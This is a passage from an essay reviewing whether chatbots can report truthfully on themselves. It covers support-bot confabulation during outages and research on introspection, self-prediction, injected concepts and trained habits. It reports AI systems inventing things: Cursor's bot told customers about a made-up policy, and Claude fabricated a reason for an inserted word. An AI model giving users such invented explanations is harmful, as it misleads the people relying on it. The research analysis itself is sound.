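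If a chatbot's explanations contradict each other, at least some are wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. According to a New York Times summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, Cursor's bot told several customers about the false policy. If a chatbot gives one explanation 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three customers will all receive it, whether or not it is true. A chatbot can easily repeat a short, obvious excuse, unlike the long document that Weiss extracted from Claude.

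A provider could make the software always choose the most likely word. This would remove most of the contradictions between answers, but the chatbot would still have no information about the real reason for an outage or suspension. Every user would get the same guess, which would probably look more trustworthy.

### What a search can find

Search gives a model information that its weights lack, but much of what people write in the first hours after an outage or suspension is speculation. When X suspended Grok, users immediately began to guess why. A chatbot that searches for its own name may find those guesses and repeat one in the first person, as in "I was suspended because...". If a user posts that reply, a later search can return it as if it came from someone who knew the reason.

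The phrase "inappropriate posts" shows how hard it can be to trace such a claim to its source. According to Gizmodo, X gave "inappropriate posts" as its reason for the suspension. Grok used the same words in one of its replies, but AFP found that nobody had given an official explanation. X may have told Gizmodo something that AFP missed, or the phrase may have started with Grok. A model that found both Gizmodo's article and Grok's reply could count them as two sources when there was only one.

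Cursor's customers could have had the same problem. They posted the email from "Sam" on Reddit before Truell corrected it, so for a while a search about the logouts might have returned mostly the invented policy. Kalai and colleagues argue that when a search doesn't produce a clear answer, the usual scoring still rewards a model for guessing.

A model with search can do much better once someone has published a reliable account. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes of the faults, and linked to the postmortem five days later. From then on, Claude could use search to look up the three faults and describe them correctly.

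However, the first fault began on 5 August, more than five weeks before Anthropic reported finding the causes. For most of that time, users who searched would have found other people's complaints but no official explanation. Even after reading the postmortem, a user can't tell whether a fault caused a particular bad answer.

Suppose that a request sent to the wrong server has a 50% chance of producing a poor answer, compared with 10% for an ordinary request. (Both figures are invented.) In the worst hour, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went astray, the chance that the fault was involved in a given poor answer was

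0.16 × 0.5 / (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.1) ≈ 49%

For earlier in August, when the share was 0.8%, the same calculation gives about 4%. If a user asked in October about a bad answer from 10 August, Claude could find the postmortem and describe the fault accurately, but blaming the fault for that answer would be wrong about 96% of the time. To do better, Claude would need the record of which server handled the request.

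## Experiments on models' reports about themselves, 2024 to 2026

A model's weights affect its replies, unlike the record of which server handled a request. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, accurately answer questions about the weights' effects, such as how it would reply to a given prompt or which habits training gave it. Researchers have tested this with cases in which they knew the right answer and the model had never read it.

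Some results are hard to dismiss as invention. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reviews several, including a study of models that training had made broadly harmful. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings shifted again after retraining corrected their behavior.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on examples of that behavior. A typical question gave the start of a Wikipedia sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation the model would write. Asking for the whole continuation would prove little, since the model could just write it. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the same sentence opening in a separate conversation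 and compared its continuation with the prediction.

At first, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 30,000 such questions with correct answers. On new sets of tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve like this by learning patterns from the examples alone. To rule that out, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, as GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35%.

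In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, none of which were about GPT-4o. When they asked the altered model to predict its own answers, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. A model reciting a memorized self-description would have kept describing the old behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates its own answer. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might reach "Fuji" partway through its layers and use the later layers to pick out the second letter, "u". This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked for the main character's name in a story they would write, or for the length of a reply. A network can hardly work out a whole story while computing one token.

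Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's were right 76.5% of the time. A model can therefore describe itself fairly accurately using only what another model could learn about it.

### Habits that training never described

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models on examples of a habit and then asked the models about it. In one experiment, the examples showed choices such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Another used examples of insecure computer code, and a third used a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. The training never described the habit, but the models could describe it, as in "The code I write is insecure."

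In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on openly available models. Even when they trained only a small add-on to a single layer, the models' answers reflected the trained habit 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game. Some questions offered only two options, such as "secure or insecure", so a random guess would be right half the time. One word-game question offered ten words, so a correct answer was less likely to be a lucky guess.

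Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could reproduce nearly all of the effect without the training by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activity. This suggests that the added numbers may push the model towards risk in general, so that it chooses gambles and also writes "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The same push would then cause both the choices and the accurate description of them, and the model needn't have examined its own choices to produce that description.

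The numbers for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When the researchers used one set in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of answers described the habit in question. This suggests that these models had not gained a general ability to describe themselves.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offer another possible explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The original training data may already have linked unsafe code with statements about writing it, so training on the code could make those statements more likely too.

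### Concepts inserted into a model's internal activity

An experimenter who changes the internal activity directly knows what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the network's intermediate values after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

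dust pattern = values for "dust" − average values for other words

Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to one layer while the model answered, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the correct concept. Otherwise the model could have written about the concept, such as dust, and then inferred the injection from its own text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) contrasts this early detection with Golden Gate Claude, which seemed unaware of its obsession until it had repeatedly mentioned the bridge.

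At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The model usually noticed nothing when the injection was too weak. Injections that were too strong made it write about specks of dust or produce garbled text.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered no to, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. This is good evidence that some of the reports depended on the injection in a way that a general bias toward yes doesn't explain.

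The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Someone asking an ordinary chatbot how it works wouldn't normally include such an explanation.

Lindsey also tested whether a model could recognize words it hadn't chosen. After a sentence about a crooked painting, Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude typically called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's internal activity before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation, saying it had been thinking of a short story. The text was identical both times, so Claude's answer must have depended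 on that earlier activity.

Even a successful report can contain made-up details. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected an injection and named the concept, but could not verify its remarks about how the injection felt. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases models "are making things up" when they answer questions about themselves.

### Tests that found no special access

Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in 21 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, and measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce:

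direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

Researchers also asked the models which of two sentences was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's. The models tested included versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

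The models' stated judgments about grammar were mostly right, but they matched a model's own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. The correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Song and colleagues got the same result when the models chose between two next words, including in nonsense sentences where neither choice was correct.

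Song and colleagues' comparison is stricter than the one in *Looking Inward*, which tested Llama against GPT-4o. Those models differ in many ways, so each might find its own kind of behavior easier to learn. But Song and colleagues gave their models no practice at self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* had also done poorly before training on 30,000 examples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

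Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the model's internal activity in some runs but not others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that the answer from an altered run pointed more strongly to a change than the answer from an unaltered run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

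The models' internal values contained the information needed to detect the changes. A linear probe, like the one Anthropic uses in its classifiers, detected them from those values with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task answered correctly in all 200 test trials, half of which involved no change. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a change. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs when a model converts its internal state into words.

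The choice of layer can greatly affect such results. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, altered its internal activity at one of them and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at layer 0, the earliest, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Ferrara's tests at varying depths used layers between 8 and 31, so they could have missed an ability that appears only with earlier changes or in larger models.

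Rubin and colleagues also report that a probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in a network whose weights were still random. The network's structure alone therefore carries some trace of the change to the point where the answer begins. A trained model that reports the right sentence may be using this easily available signal, in which case its success would be little evidence that it can explain its reasoning.

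### Five ingredients that Llama learned to avoid

Chatbot users more often ask about rules, such as what a model has learned not to do. The preprint *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) studies such rules using recipes. Agarwal trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, using 900 dishes for training and another 100 for testing.

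One version learned from example recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients, for instance butter with olive oil. The prompts never mentioned a rule. Another version learned by reinforcement, and its reward was the share of the five ingredients that each recipe left out. Agarwal expected reinforcement learning to better preserve the model's ability to state the rule, because the model would have to infer what earned the reward.

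A third version had a two-part reward. It earned points for leaving out the ingredients when asked what it would use itself, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. The results were:

| Test | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained by reward | Two-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists none of the five when asked what it would use | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 3% |
| Includes at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% | 91% |
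| Average number, out of five, that it says it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Names at least one as avoided after being told it was trained to avoid some ingredients | 65% | 19% | 18.7% | 65% |

Training on examples and training by reward both produced the habit. When asked to write a recipe, these versions avoided all five ingredients 93.7% and 96% of the time, respectively. But they named fewer of the ingredients as things they avoided, and often left the ingredients out even when describing what a chef would use. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress the words in any setting, and that the reward caused more damage than the examples. This suppression makes it hard for a model to name the ingredients it avoids.

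The two-part reward failed because its parts had opposite effects on the model's use of the same words. Whenever the model got better at leaving out the ingredients for itself, it got worse at including them for the chef, and it ended up using them almost everywhere.

Agarwal also added 20 example answers, each naming all five ingredients, to the 900 recipes. The average number listed stayed at 0.16, and the share of answers that followed the rule fell from 90% to 78%. The model did get better at naming an avoided ingredient after being told about its training, from 19% to 43%. Agarwal didn't test how many examples would restore the full list.

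The untrained model had no such rule to report, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.16 need not mean a loss of self-knowledge. If it said it avoided butter, it was usually describing a restriction it didn't have. The version with the two-part reward named the most ingredients as avoided but used them in nearly every dish. A higher score on this test can therefore mean a less accurate self-report. The question was also about a particular dish, and few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients, so even a truthful model would often score well below five.

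The last row of the table has a similar problem. Before training, the model was falsely told that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, yet it named one of the five ingredients in 65% of cases. ChatGPT similarly apologized for advice about radishes it had never given.

Agarwal also asked the model "what ingredients would you personally use?" and compared its answers with the recipes it then wrote. For each ingredient, the answer matched the recipe 87.8% of the time. This is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that a model can tell users what it will do even when it can't list its rules.

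However, someone who knew only how often the model used each ingredient could have scored 77.4%. The model's answers beat that score by 10.4 percentage points, and the best probe of its internal values beat it by 6.4. The question also comes close to asking for the recipe itself, and a model can produce two similar ingredient lists without knowing anything about its habits. Binder's team avoided this problem by asking for a property of the answer instead of the answer.

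It is also unclear whether the 87.8% comes from a model with the trained rule, because Agarwal doesn't identify which version produced the numbers. The model in this comparison used garlic in 81% of its recipes, which is impossible for a model that avoids all five ingredients more than 90% of the time. The numbers look more like the untrained model's. If so, the match shows that a model's ingredient lists resemble its recipes, but it is not evidence about a rule from training.

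The tests used one small model, five harmless ingredients and one wording of each question. They show that a model can follow a habit without listing it when asked, but not how often this happens with a commercial chatbot's safety rules.

### What the dispute turns on

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, identifies three standards in this research. Some researchers require only that a model describe itself reliably, others that the internal state it describes cause the description, and others that the model know something an outsider couldn't infer.

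The model that prefers gambles passes the first of these tests, and probably the second. It may not pass the third, since anyone who had read its choices could describe them equally well. Claude's report of an injected concept does better on the third, because an outsider reading the conversation would see no sign of the injection. Lindsey also requires the model to internally register the state as its own before describing it, and says the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

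Once these standards are separated, the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Song and colleagues found no special access in models without practice, while Binder's team found some after extensive practice. Ferrara's models couldn't report a change until one of them was fine-tuned to do so. It is plausible that networks often contain usable information about themselves, but that ordinary training does little to make them report it accurately.

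The harder disagreement is whether the most capable models have acquired the ability without special training. Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and outsiders can't insert patterns into those models because they don't have the weights. The negative results come from open models, most of them much smaller. Repeating Ferrara's controls in a current commercial model would be more informative than testing another small model.

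### Why this knowledge stops at the model

None of these experiments tested whether a model could report that a classifier had blocked a message, which model had written an earlier reply, or that software had removed part of the conversation. The closest is a variant of Ferrara's test that removes the earlier text before the question, but the question is about the altered activity, not the missing text. Ferrara also mentions a study of a sampling setting, which is outside the network but can leave a visible trace because a more random setting produces stranger text.

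Training in one kind of self-knowledge may not transfer easily even to related kinds. Binder and colleagues gave their trained models the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The models improved on a task about predicting their own tokens, which resembled their training, but showed no consistent improvement on the other tasks.

In Rubin's test, the altered sentence leaves a trace in the network's later activity, which a model could learn to read. A message removed by software in the surrounding system leaves no such trace, so a model couldn't recover it even with perfect access to its own internal values.

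The bread test offers at most a limited way around this. Claude could disown the word that someone else had put in its reply because "bread" was an unlikely thing for it to write. If the inserted text is something the model might well have written, its earlier internal activity gives it little reason to object. The same text also produces the same internal activity whether the model, another model or a classifier's software supplied it.

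Suppose a stock refusal appears under the model's name after the question about bleach, and the model knows that it would refuse this question itself 2% of the time. If a classifier blocks 8% of such questions, then out of 10,000, the classifier blocks 800 and the model refuses 184 (2% of the remaining 9,200), so about 81% of the refusals in the history come from the classifier. If the classifier instead blocks 0.1%, it blocks 10 and the model refuses about 200, so only about 5% come from the classifier. The model knows its own refusal rate exactly in both cases, but to choose the likelier explanation it also needs the classifier's rate, which is a fact about another program.

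If a router switches a conversation from GPT-5 to GPT-4o, GPT-4o might recognize that an earlier reply is unlike its own writing, but it couldn't tell from that alone that GPT-5 wrote it.

There is a partial exception when a provider adds patterns to the network's activity, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude, because the reply then depends on something besides the context and the weights. A model might notice something odd, as Opus 4.1 sometimes did, but it still wouldn't know who made the change or why.

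Researchers could test whether a model knows what the surrounding system has done. They could take 1,000 conversations in which a classifier inserted a refusal and 1,000 in which the model wrote the same words, with everything else in the context identical, and ask the model which had happened. If it did better than chance, the researchers should first look for a difference in the context that they had missed. Counting how often the model says it can't tell would be more useful than scoring its guesses, because "I can't tell" is the right answer every time in this test.
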